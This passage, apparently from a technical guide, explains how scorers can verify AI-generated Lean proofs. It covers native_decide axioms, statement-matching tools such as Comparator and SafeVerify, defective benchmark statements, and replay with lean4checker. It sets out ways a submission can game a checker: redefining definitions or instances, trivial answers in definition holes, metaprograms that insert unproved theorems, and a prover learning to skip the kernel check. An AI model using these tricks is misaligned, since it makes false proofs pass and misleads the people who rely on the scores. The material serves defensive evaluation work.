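The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. About 90 minutes after the company reported it, the contributor hargoniX opened a fix for a related memory-safety problem, and the team merged the fix roughly three hours after the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) describes the memory problem as a use after free, in which a program reads memory it has already released. Another contributor, Rob23oba, repaired the disagreement itself five days after the report. Lean 4.34.0-rc1, a release candidate,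 contains the patch.

The axiom printout exposed the false proof by listing a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which `native_decide` had added to the three standard ones. A harness with the standard approved list would have rejected that axiom. A harness that looked only for errors and `sorry` would probably have counted the theorem as proved. A rule against submitters' own `implemented_by` and `extern` functions would not have helped, since the faulty code came with Lean.

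The runtime had also failed in April 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that a Claude agent ran 105 million randomized tests on a verified compression library and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent did find a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean 4 until then. The fix was released on 14 April, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

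### From one general axiom to one per computation

Up to Lean 4.28, the kernel took part in native evaluation. Kyle Miller described the steps in *Linter for native_decide*, the thread that Rothgang (2025) started. The tactic defined an auxiliary Boolean constant for d(P), then stated a lemma using the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool`, under which a Boolean expression equals whatever its compiled evaluation returns. The kernel called the compiled code to check the lemma. Lean's documentation lists two related axioms. `Lean.ofReduceNat` does the same for natural numbers. `Lean.trustCompiler`, whose statement is just `True`, has no mathematical content and appears in the printout to mark that a proof trusts the compiler.

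Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different design in February 2026, and Lean 4.29.0 adopted it. The tactic now runs the computation itself. If the answer is true, the tactic adds an axiom asserting exactly that result, and the kernel never calls the compiler. For one of Breitner's test theorems, the printout changed from

```text
[propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
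```

to

```text
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The new name identifies the theorem and the tactic, and an editor can jump from it to the line that added the axiom.

Scorers that search for forbidden axiom names need to be updated, because a check for `Lean.trustCompiler` will pass every `native_decide` proof written in Lean 4.29 or later. Scorers that approve only the three standard axioms need no change. The check for `Lean.trustCompiler` had already been unreliable because of an earlier bug, recorded in Lean's release notes, in which the audit did not follow axioms cited by other axioms. The name could therefore be missing from the printout of a theorem that `native_decide` had proved. In *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, Hanson (January 2026) noted that Mathlib's daily check with an external checker approved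 this name, but would still catch native proofs because `Lean.ofReduceBool` was not on its list of approved axioms.

Up to Lean version 4.28, scorers could permit native evaluation by allowing three extra axiom names. Now each theorem that uses it brings its own axioms. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports 1,215 for a single theorem, and Tomar's final theorem has 4,381,047. Scorers can't list these names in advance, so they have to accept any name that fits a pattern. Axiom Math's proof-checking service supports such patterns, but its documentation, *verify_proof*, advises against them for untrusted code, because a submitter can declare a false axiom with a matching name.

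### The case for accepting it

Tomar's theorem illustrates what compiled evaluation makes possible. It says that any method of a standard kind for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices needs at least 23 multiplications if the entries are 0 and 1 with arithmetic modulo 2. The proof rules out all methods with 22 by an enormous search. The search programs write certificates, records that a simpler program can check, amounting to about 13 terabytes. For each type of certificate c, Tomar wrote a checker in Lean and proved a theorem of the form

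check(c) = true → Q,

where Q is the part of the result that the certificate supports. These proofs use only the three standard axioms. Compiled code supplies only the fact that check(c) = true, so neither the search programs nor the scripts that distributed the work need to be correct. If one of them leaves out a case, a later proof fails. Tomar notes that the formal proofs of the four colour theorem and of the Kepler conjecture relied on the same method.

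In the thread *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard compared trusting compiled code with ordinary mathematical practice. For the ternary Goldbach theorem, mathematicians accepted a check of all numbers up to 10³⁰ by custom code that may have run only once. Ulrik Buchholtz replied that native evaluation inside Lean should still be many orders of magnitude more trustworthy than such code.

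The best-developed example of limited trust is `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers, such as machine integers. It translates a statement into a logical circuit and then into a large Boolean formula. An external program called a SAT solver shows that no counterexample exists and produces a certificate. Compiled Lean code checks the certificate and the translation, so nobody has to trust the solver. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, defended the tactic in the thread that Carneiro (2025) opened, *ofReduceBool and all that*. He argued that only the replacement functions in Lean's core library can affect it, and that people can review those. Lean's developers call the trusted base of `bv_decide` larger than the kernel's but "still fixed and vetted".

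Carneiro suspected that the kernel could handle small certificates. Böving replied that practical problems produce circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and he guessed that a kernel version would help perhaps 0.1 percent of users. *SafeJIT* (2026), on a just-in-time compiler verified down to its machine code, includes the compiled checker behind `bv_decide` in its trusted base but does not use `native_decide` in any of its proofs.

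### The case against it

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, wrote in the 2022 thread that he deeply regretted adding the kernel feature behind `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Lean's compiler was new, complex and full of corner cases that could be used to prove False. Carneiro had suggested that somebody could audit the compiler once its extension points were out of the way. De Moura asked who would do the audit, and pointed out that even heavily tested compilers have bugs that an adversary can exploit. He feared that Lean would accept an important theorem because of a compiler bug. The string-slicing bug later showed that this concern was realistic, although triggering the bug required an input that an honest proof would be unlikely to use.

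Carneiro's main objection in 2025 was that the set of things to trust had no limit, because any file can add replacement functions. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from seeing the compiler axiom, and only its absence was informative. He demonstrated this with a file in which `bv_decide` seemed to prove False. The file had privately changed what the compiler ran for one definition, and neither the axiom printout nor the printed definitions showed the change. Lean kept no record of which replacements the compiler had used. The new axioms partly fix this tracking problem by naming the tactic that produced them. But Böving and Carneiro had already agreed, when discussing a separate axiom for `bv_decide`, that a special name would not stop a submitter who wanted to cheat.

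Native proofs also lose the protection of a second checker. The Lean Language Reference notes that lean4checker and Comparator cannot check them because these tools cannot access the compiler. With the new design, a second kernel can still check the rest of the proof, but it must accept each axiom without proof. Tomar points out that an independent replay of his first proof would recheck the general theorems and the argument that all cases are covered, but none of the 4.4 million evaluations.

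Verifying the compiler would close this gap, but nobody expects that soon. Carneiro explained in Voss's thread that Lean derives both the kernel's version of a definition and the compiled version from an earlier form that it does not store, so a checker that reads .olean files lacks information it would need. In GasStationManager's thread *Automated verification of native_decide* (2025), Böving wrote that the developers did not want to repair proofs every time they changed the compiler. He considered a separate, trusted evaluation engine more realistic.

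Mathlib does not accept proofs that use native evaluation. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, builds on Mathlib's definitions, but its theorems use native evaluation, so Mathlib cannot include them.

The two sides were closer in 2022 than their later arguments suggest. Carneiro defended `native_decide` for computations too large for the kernel but agreed that Mathlib should ban it in most of the library. De Moura accepted it for experiments and for software projects with no adversarial members. A scorer of unreviewed AI submissions cannot assume good faith, and the submitter normally chooses which code to run. Böving's general defence of `native_decide` also depended on not letting a third party inject code into the computation.

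### What a scorer can do

AI systems use `native_decide` often enough that scorers need a policy on it. GasStationManager named Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 as known to use it in proofs, and described most of these uses as benign. They tend to settle small base cases, like the ten cases above.

Banning `native_decide` is the simplest policy, and the standard axiom audit enforces the ban. Searching the text for `native_decide` is less reliable because, as Miller noted, users can get the same behaviour through `decide +native` or a configuration option. For small calculations, the ban makes some extra work for honest solvers. GasStationManager wrote instructions for an AI coding agent to replace each use with an ordinary proof, and tried them on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina's miniF2F solutions. All the attempts eventually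 succeeded, though some took much longer than others. Morrison preferred to have AI developers switch the tactic off by default.

A ban on `native_decide` is harder to work around when the kernel cannot evaluate the solver's code efficiently. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a competitive card game, 145 of 2,627 theorems use `native_decide`. The matrix calculations depend on a loop function that the kernel does not unfold well, so `decide` fails or runs out of time. According to the paper, a kernel-checked version is possible but would take a lot of work to write. A harness that bans `native_decide` would reject all 145 theorems, even if they are all true.

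A scorer can instead permit native evaluation and report it separately, for instance with one score for proofs that use only the standard axioms and another that includes native ones. Honest solvers then still get credit for large calculations, but in a category with a weaker guarantee. Axiom Math's service has a narrower option. It rejects native axioms by default, but on Lean 4.29.0 or later a scorer can choose to allow those that `bv_decide` generates. Axiom Math also says the service trusts the Lean environment, so a submission with malicious metaprograms could defeat it.

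The separate category is meaningful only if the scorer checks each axiom's statement as well as its name. A genuine axiom states that a particular Boolean calculation returned true. The scorer also has to know that the compiled code matches the definitions, and rerunning the same code will not reveal a replacement function that returns wrong answers. As an extra check, Tomar re-ran a sample of his batches in Lean's interpreter, which bypasses the compiled library. The interpreter was 45 to 200 times slower, so he re-ran only 382 of the 744 batches he had selected, mostly the smaller ones. All 382 gave identical results, but the check still relied on Lean's compiler, which produces the code that the interpreter runs.

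The strictest policy requires a certificate that the kernel can check. The solver may use any program to find the answer, but must submit data, a checker, and a proof that the checker is correct. The kernel then evaluates the checker on the data. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* splits its search into 3,204 such calculations, which the kernel evaluates using `decide +kernel`. An automatic audit rejects any theorem that depends on a constant with `_native` in its name.

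Tomar later produced a proof of this kind for the matrix theorem, and its printout lists only the three standard axioms. The kernel evaluates more slowly than compiled code, and one enumeration in the original proof had 740 billion nodes, too many for the kernel, so he had to find new mathematical arguments that reduced the work to about a tenth. He also did not keep all the certificates. When he rechecked a sample of 9,165 parts of the finished proof, he could not replay 3,253 because files they depended on no longer existed. The other 5,912 passed. He then regenerated 24 randomly chosen groups of files from another part of the proof, and all led to the same statements as before.

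Requiring kernel checking under a time limit can also rule out large calculations. Axiom Math's service stops after 120 seconds by default and never runs longer than 900. If Tomar's ratio held for another problem, a calculation that takes one second in compiled code would take between 100 and 1,000 seconds in the kernel, so a correct proof could time out. A scorer who requires kernel-checked certificates therefore has to allow more time or set problems that do not need long calculations.

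In Voss's thread, Rute suggested a compromise of using `native_decide` as a first approximation and replacing it with a more trustworthy proof later. A solver could test ideas with the tactic, but the scorer would credit only the replacement proof. For problems that need a long calculation, the scorer could also write and review the checker and accept only certificate data from the solver. The scorer would still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, but the solver would no longer choose the code being compiled and run.

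## Checking that the submission proves the set theorem

A proof can pass the kernel and use only the approved axioms, yet prove a different theorem from the one the scorer set. The proof of 1 + 0 = 0 did this by redefining addition. The Lean Language Reference treats whether a proof is valid and what its statement means as separate questions.

Suppose the scorer sets the odd-number theorem with its own definitions:

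```lean
import Mathlib

def oddNumber (k : ℕ) : ℕ := 2 * k + 1

def sumOdds : ℕ → ℕ
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => sumOdds n + oddNumber n

theorem sumOdds_eq (n : ℕ) : sumOdds n = n ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

A submission could avoid the intended proof in several ways:

| What the submission changes | Text of the theorem | Where the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the condition `n < 10` | Different | In the theorem's type |
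| It gives `^` a new meaning, under which `n ^ 2` is `sumOdds n` | Same | In the theorem's type, which names a different instance |
| It defines `sumOdds n` as `n ^ 2` | Same | In the body of `sumOdds` |
| It defines `oddNumber k` as (k + 1)² − k², so that the sum cancels term by term | Same | In the body of `oddNumber`, which the theorem uses only through `sumOdds` |

In the last three cases the theorem's text is unchanged, so a harness that compares only that text will accept them. A harness can instead require the whole challenge file to appear in the submission word for word, as the first stage of the FATE harness does for the original definitions and lemmas. That catches the altered definitions but not the new meaning of `^`, which comes from lines added between `sumOdds` and the theorem and leaves every original line in place. To catch that, the text check would have to rely on its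 list of banned keywords.

### Matching the explicit terms

Comparator and similar tools compare what Lean produced from the two files. The documentation of Lean FRO's *Comparator*, written by the organisation that develops Lean, describes the comparison, which works as follows on the example:

1. The scorer writes the challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the theorem names to check and the permitted axioms in a configuration file.
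2. Lean compiles the challenge and solution files separately, so nothing in the solution affects how Lean reads the challenge.
3. Comparator looks up `sumOdds_eq` in both results and rejects the submission if the solution does not contain it.
4. It compares the two statements in their explicit form, where every instance and universe level is visible.
5. It collects every constant in the challenge's statement, then every constant that those declarations use, and so on until it finds no new ones. Each of these declarations must be the same in both results.

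Write T for the explicit statement, and D for the set of constants collected in the last step. The subscripts C and S stand for challenge and solution. The submission passes this part of the check if

T_C = T_S, and decl_C(c) = decl_S(c) for every c in D.

Here "=" means the two terms are identical, symbol for symbol. The set D contains `sumOdds` and `oddNumber`, along with the natural numbers, the power operation and the library definitions they depend on. It excludes lemmas and definitions that appear only in the proof, so the solver can add as many as the proof needs. Comparator also runs its axiom and kernel checks on the solution.

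Universe levels matter for more abstract theorems. The set theorem might cover groups of any size, while the submission proves it only for groups in Lean's lowest universe. The two statements can differ by a single character, but the second is weaker.

An earlier design of Comparator left a gap in the collection of constants. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a discussion of the Lean checker that became Comparator, Joseph Myers asked whether a solution could tamper with the prelude, the basic definitions that every Lean file normally imports. Henrik Böving, who was developing the checker, answered that the comparison would notice changes to any part that the challenge's statement used. A solution could in principle alter another part and use it only in the proof, though he thought this unlikely. According to the current documentation, Comparator closes this gap for the declarations to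 which the kernel gives special meaning. It always compares them, even if the statement doesn't use them, and both files must import the default prelude.

Other tools apply similar rules. Axiom Math's service returns an error if a required declaration is missing, if a theorem has become a definition, or if a type or definition body has changed. In its sample output, the required theorem was 2 = 2 and the candidate proved 1 = 1. SafeVerify checks that each declaration in the scorer's file has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and it compares the bodies of complete definitions.

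There is little evidence on how often AI systems alter statements. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem*, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 problems from each of six benchmarks. It produced 139 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, and SafeVerify accepted 118 of them. Patel attributed most failures across the agents he tested to `native_decide`, and mentioned that another model occasionally added axioms. He reported no altered statements. An axiom audit alone would have caught most of what SafeVerify rejected in these runs.

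### Correct proofs that fail the match

Comparing explicit terms can also reject a legitimate proof. In *Track checking function in Pantograph*, Aniva (2025) described a similar comparison in Pantograph, a tool for working with Lean from other programs, and Eric Wieser replied with a test case. The challenge states that the set of pairs (x, y) with xy < 0 is empty, which is true for natural numbers. The solution contains the same theorem, word for word, but first defines that set under the name `bar`.

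The two theorems look the same but elaborate differently. To take a pair (x, y) apart, Lean creates a helper function and names it after the declaration that needed it. In the challenge, the helper is `foo._match_1`. In the solution, Lean has already created an equivalent helper for `bar`, so it reuses `bar._match_1`. Wieser thought that Lean stores these helpers by value within a file. The explicit statements therefore name different constants, although they mean the same thing.

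Aniva confirmed that Pantograph rejected the example, and Böving said that SafeVerify and his own tool would too. Aniva then found that Pantograph could accept it by unfolding every definition that did not occur in both files. Böving advised against such cleverness in a checker that has to withstand attacks, and warned that Lean's standard function for unfolding these helpers relies on unverified information. He suggested changing how the scorer states the problem, by putting the statement in a separate file as a definition:

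```lean
import Mathlib

def OddSumStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = n ^ 2
```

The challenge and the solution both import this file and prove a theorem of type `OddSumStatement`. Lean elaborates the sum only once, before it reads anything the solver wrote, so new definitions in the solution can no longer change the statement's explicit form.

*Lean Eval*, a benchmark from Lean's developers, separates the files in a similar way. `Challenge.lean` contains the trusted statement, and solvers write their proofs in `Submission.lean` and helper files. Another file, `Solution.lean`, connects the submitted theorem to the name that Comparator checks. Solvers are not supposed to edit `Challenge.lean` or `Solution.lean`.

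Comparing types up to definitional equality avoids some wrong rejections. Axiom Math's service does this by default. According to its documentation, comparing types at face value is faster but may very rarely reject valid proofs. Myers pointed out that changed imports can make Lean pick a different but definitionally equal instance, which a symbol-for-symbol comparison would reject. Comparator still uses the stricter rule.

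Testing for definitional equality can reject valid proofs. In *Does anyone use Comparator*, Rute (2025) asked AI developers how they checked their proofs. Thomas Zhu replied that the team behind Seed-Prover, an AI prover from ByteDance, tested whether the final theorem was definitionally equal to the original, which wrongly rejected a few proofs. One cause was a standard header, `open Classical`, before the theorem. It lets Lean use the axiom of choice to decide whether any proposition is true, so Lean may pick a different decision procedure for a statement that needs one, for example to count the elements with some property. The two versions are provably equal, but the kernel's computation rules can't show this. Zhu's team inspected the rejected proofs by hand and confirmed that they were not hacks.

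Rute described himself as torn between fear of AI hacks and fear of rejecting good code. For a published benchmark, rejecting too much is the safer error. Solvers can complain about a false rejection, and a person can review the few disputed cases, but nobody has a reason to complain about a false acceptance.

### Where the challenge file comes from

Comparator's guarantee depends on the challenge file being correct, and many projects have no challenge file. An AI system may produce a long development ending in the desired theorem, with no independent statement to compare it with. Rute proposed a tool that would extract a short challenge project, containing only the statement and its definitions, given the theorem's name. Böving called automatic extraction from an untrusted source an easy trap.

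In the odd-number example, if the submission defines `sumOdds n` as `n ^ 2`, a tool that extracts the challenge from the submission will copy that definition. The challenge and the solution will then match because both come from the submission, and Comparator will accept a proof that n² = n².

An extracted file can still help if somebody reads it. Boris Alexeev, who has used AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, said that he checked his proofs by hand or with a script that was easy to exploit. Rute encouraged him to extract a challenge afterwards and run Comparator. A reader could then inspect a short file instead of thousands of lines, and Comparator would establish that the long proof matched it. For theorems that are easy to state, Rute also suggested the safer method of writing the statement again independently and using the original development to prove the new version.

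*TAIL* (Vergo, 2025) applies the same idea to the layout of a project. It provides a template for AI-generated proofs and a program that checks whether a project follows it. The template separates the main statement and its definitions from the proof, so a reviewer has less to read. *TAIL* has a strict mode that forbids new definitions and a relaxed mode that allows them.

Rute liked the separation, and that the template did not assume a trusted party had written the statement beforehand. But he thought the program's checks were ad hoc and would both admit fake proofs and reject good ones. Many banned particular keywords, and a submitter could work around these bans. The template also put all definitions in one place, including those needed only for the proof. A proof by counterexample may have to construct a complicated object, and reviewers would have to read its definition even though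 the theorem does not mention it.

Vergo replied that most of the checks came from unwanted behaviour he had seen in language models. He had tried checking the explicit terms but found it much slower. He then proposed that TAIL's program should only check whether projects follow the template, and that established tools such as SafeVerify or Comparator should check the proofs. A reader still has to approve the statement, since the submitter wrote it.

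### Problems that ask for an answer

Many competition problems ask the solver to find something and then prove it correct. The odd-number problem could read "find a formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers". The challenge then has two gaps:

```lean
import Mathlib

def formula (n : ℕ) : ℕ := sorry

theorem formula_correct (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ k ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * k + 1) = formula n := by
  sorry
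```

An ordinary comparison would reject every solution, because the solver has to change the body of `formula`. In October 2025 Böving saw two ways around this. The scorer could name the definitions whose bodies need not match, or ask for a single object that combines the answer with a proof that it is correct. Comparator now supports the first option, under the name "definition holes". For each hole, it checks that the name, type, universe levels and safety level match, and that the new definition type-checks and uses only permitted axioms.

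The obvious answer to the problem above is `n ^ 2`, but the solver could also define `formula n` as the sum from the question. The theorem would then be that the sum equals itself, which takes one step to prove.

In a more striking example from Lean FRO, the challenge asks the solver to define a proposition called `ChallengeSolution` and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if `ChallengeSolution` does. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, with a proof that would settle the hypothesis. A solver can instead define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof then only has to show that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and Comparator accepts it.

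The scorer cannot fix this by adding conditions to the theorem. Let a be the formula n² and b the sum copied from the question. Anyone can prove that a and b agree for every n, so Lean treats them as equal functions. It follows that

Q(a) ↔ Q(b)

for every property Q that Lean can express. A condition that accepts the good answer also accepts the useless one. The difference is in how the solver wrote the answer, and Lean's logic does not let a theorem refer to that. Axiom Math says that the meaning of "closed-form solution" is ambiguous and perhaps a philosophical question, so its service accepts any definition of the right type in the hole.

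A judge therefore has to look at the answer itself. Comparator's documentation says that hole solutions must "always be checked with an additional (potentially human) verifier". How hard this is depends on the problem. For a yes-or-no question, a short program can require the definition to be literally `True` or `False`. If the answer is a number, Myers suggested that the scorer put the expected numeral in the challenge file used for checking and tell solvers to write their answer in the same form. He mentioned Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as a case where many forms are legitimate, so someone has to judge each one.

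Some holes leave little to judge. In Morrison's *def-hole minimal example*, the solver has to define a number `foo` and prove that it equals 37, so the theorem fixes the answer. In another small example, from Comparator's documentation, the solver can define any number greater than 37, so 38 fully meets the request.

*Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open mathematical problems stated in Lean, uses `answer(sorry)` to mark the unknown part of a statement, such as the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart never share a colour. Its maintainers warn that a solver asked which numbers have some property can answer with "the set of numbers that have this property". They say that deciding whether an answer is meaningful is outside the project's scope.

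Tools also differ in which definitions they allow the solver to change. SafeVerify lets the body of a definition differ if the scorer's version depends on `sorry`. Suppose the challenge leaves `formula` open, defines `err n` as the difference between the true sum and `formula n`, and asks for a proof that `err n` is always 0. The definition of `err` is complete, but it depends on `sorry` through `formula`, so a solver could replace `err` with a function that always returns 0. SafeVerify's documentation explains this and suggests making `err` take the formula as an input, which removes the dependence on `sorry`. In Comparator, the scorer instead lists by name the definitions the solver may fill in.

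A solver may also want to show that no answer exists. For a challenge that leaves `answer` open and claims P(`answer`), Axiom Math's service can check a disproof of the form

∀ answer, ¬P(answer).

It does not count as a disproof to show that one particular answer fails.

### When the challenge itself is wrong

The match establishes that the submission proves the scorer's statement, but not that the statement expresses what the scorer meant. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the challenge file among the risks that remain after Comparator accepts a proof. Rute expected the challenge to contain mistakes a large share of the time.

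The broadest measurement comes from the 2026 audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, which covered about 10,000 problems in 13 variants of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, including several ports and corrected editions. They wrote 12 automated checkers that inspect the explicit form of each statement. When a checker finds a risky operation, such as division by b, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that the operation is safe, in this case that b is not 0, and reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails. Other checkers search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and added axioms.

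The checkers reported 4,833 findings. The paper's abstract counts 398 of them as mechanically certified defects, while the main text says 399. The counts for the individual variants add up to 398:

| Benchmark | Variants | Problems, counting each variant | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
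| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These totals are not error rates, because the variants overlap and one problem can produce several findings. Half of the certified defects are the 199 axiom findings in ProverBench, and an added axiom can be true, like the inequality discussed earlier. The other 199 amount to about 2 percent of the problems. Most of the remaining findings are warnings about operations that may be harmless, including 1,518 about division by zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 pointed to an operation with no safeguard.

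The number of defects also depends heavily on the benchmark's edition. An early Lean 4 port of miniF2F had 13 certified defects, a later version of the same port had 6, and the corrected edition from the AI company Harmonic had none. Researchers often don't report which edition they used. Even if a statement's text stays the same, its meaning can change when Mathlib revises a definition it uses.

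In one FormalMath problem, the choice of number type makes the statement false. The problem asks for a proof that the numbers of the form a² + 1 are a proper subset of those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. This is true with ordinary subtraction, where b = a + 2 gives b² − 4b + 5 = a² + 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, so b² − 4b becomes 0 for b from 1 to 4 and the expression is never below 5. The second set therefore lacks 2 = 1² + 1, which is in the first, so the Lean statement has no proof.

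Errors can also make a problem trivial. An earlier version of CombiBench included a problem about an infinite word that repeats with smallest period N. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and every word counts as having period 0 because a shift by 0 changes nothing, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. The audit includes a model's proof that derives the theorem from this contradiction. Comparator would accept that proof because the faulty condition is in the challenge file. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the problem.

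In other cases the formal version omits part of the task. A 1983 Olympiad problem in miniF2F asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but several versions include only the inequality. The source can be wrong too. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The substitution turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The Lean version also omits the definition of u.

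Reviewers can also be mistaken. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet statement about linear maps for omitting the textbook's condition that the space V has finite dimension, which they say the theorem needs. But with the axiom of choice, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, which is enough to prove the result in any dimension. The Lean statement is therefore true, and more general than the textbook's.

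To measure the effect on scores, the audit took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets and corrected them by hand. The originals were unprovable, so neither of the two provers solved any of them:

| Prover | Original statements | Corrected statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Impossible problems lower a score because every prover must fail them. The sample consists only of defective problems, so it does not show how much the score of a whole benchmark would change. Statements that are easier than the originals raise a score. ProofNet#, a corrected edition of ProofNet, repairs some of these statements, and the provers' pass rates fell on the repaired versions, though the paper gives no figures for the drop. Since the two effects can partly cancel, a plausible overall score does not show that the individual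 problems are sound.

Automated checkers miss a statement that is well formed but has the wrong meaning, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare the informal and formal versions. They tested this on 92 problems, each judged for six kinds of error. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of the errors it reported were real. Its reports are useful for deciding what people should read first, but people still make the final judgement. The audit also recommends switching off the `autoImplicit` option, under which Lean can treat a misspelled variable as a new hidden parameter without reporting an error.

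The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* rely on human review and plan to run Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof from time to time to look for misstated problems. An unexpectedly easy proof suggests that a problem may be misstated. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Harmonic's prover Aristotle settled Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

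## Re-checking a stored proof

A matching statement is little evidence of a valid proof if the kernel never checked that proof. A metaprogram in the submitted file can bypass the check by editing the environment directly, because the environment is ordinary Lean data.

Limperg (2023) showed in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* that this takes little code. His metaprogram wrote a theorem called `falso`, with the statement False, directly into the environment's table of constants, with a meaningless expression in place of a proof. Lean does not re-check what is already in the environment, so the kernel accepted an ordinary theorem that cited `falso`. Kevin Buzzard printed the axioms of such a theorem, and Lean reported none. A submission could insert `sum_first_n_odds` in the same way, with exactly the statement the scorer set.

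Carneiro had known about the trick for some time. Lean 3 kept the environment in a sealed C++ object, which users could change only through a fixed set of functions, but Lean 4 represents it in Lean itself. Carneiro did not consider this a soundness bug, because the trick bypasses the kernel and does not affect the logic. Arthur Adjedj wanted to let users add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, thought the problem was more general, because metaprograms run in the same process as the rest of Lean, which rules out absolute soundness there.

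Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` turns off the kernel check, so a prover can skip it without a clever metaprogram. Rute imagined a prover in training that learns to do this when its proofs pass the tactics but fail in the kernel. He thought it might happen rarely enough to go unnoticed. Eric Wieser pointed out that badly written Lean code that generates declarations automatically could also add them without a check, by accident.

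Wieser also tried re-checking a declaration inside the session, with a command that compares its proof with its statement. Kyle Miller found a way around it even after he had strengthened the command. If two theorems cite each other as proof, each looks correct as long as the other is in the environment. A checker has to rebuild the environment one declaration at a time to expose the circle.

### Replay with lean4checker

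Morrison posted a prototype that did this the day after Limperg's message. It rejected `falso` because the supposed proof had the wrong type. It also rejected a second forgery, `super_false`, with the message that the constant `super_false` was unknown, which is what happens when a proof cites its own theorem. The prototype became lean4checker. For a file containing the odd-number theorem, lean4checker works as follows:

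1. Load the environment that the file's imports provide, here Mathlib.
2. Read the file's own declarations and proof terms from its .olean file.
3. Send these to the kernel again, each one after the declarations it uses.
4. Report an error if the kernel rejects any of them.

The tool never runs the submission's tactics or commands, so they cannot interfere with the second check. The replay function is part of Lean, and other programs use it too. One is the REPL, which lets other software send commands to Lean (Morrison, 2024, *Lean.Replay*). Limperg added that the proof-search tactic Aesop uses replay to combine environments from different branches of its search, because this seemed safer than copying declarations across.

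By default, lean4checker takes the imports of each file as correct. In *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025), Carneiro explained why separate checks are still enough for a whole project. Each check establishes

imports of M correct ⟹ M correct

for one module M, the contents of a single file. If every module passes, starting from those that import nothing, the whole project is correct. The checks can therefore run in parallel, and a scorer can leave out libraries that somebody has already checked. The option `--fresh` instead replays everything, including the imported declarations, into one empty environment. This uses a single thread and can be much slower, but the verdict no longer depends on an earlier check of Mathlib. The Lean Language Reference recommends `--fresh` for the module that contains the theorem of interest.

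Replay catches metaprograms that add unchecked theorems, and bugs in Lean's own bookkeeping, such as errors in parallel proof processing. It uses the same kernel as the original session, so a kernel bug affects both checks. For this reason, lean4checker's documentation says that the tool is "not an external verifier", although the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) calls it an external checker. *Deprecated*, the notice on the tool's old repository page, says that Lean has included it as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0.

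lean4checker has neither a list of approved axioms nor a challenge file, so added axioms and changed statements still pass. It also takes for granted that the .olean file is well formed.

### SafeVerify

GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify to judge submitted proofs and code, adapting most of the program from lean4checker. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it for some submissions. The scorer first compiles the target file, which plays the part of the challenge file, and the submission into two .olean files. SafeVerify then does the following:

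1. It rejects the submission if it contains a definition marked `unsafe`, or, if the scorer asks for this, one marked `partial`.
2. It replays the contents of both files through the kernel.
3. It compares each target declaration with its counterpart in the submission.
4. It runs an axiom audit that allows only the standard three.

The program performs the comparison and the axiom audit on the rebuilt environments, where a metaprogram that ran during compilation cannot tamper with them. It can save its findings to a file that gives the reason for each failure, so a harness can count missing theorems, changed statements and forbidden axioms separately.

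In the tests Patel reported, SafeVerify also accepted 39 of the 45 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, and 90 of 92 from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex. The error message he quoted for one `native_decide` proof shows that it failed during replay, before any axiom check, because the kernel tried to run a compiled function that did not exist in the new session. Since Lean 4.29.0, the kernel no longer makes this call, so such proofs should now pass replay and fail the axiom audit instead.

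#### Partial and unsafe definitions

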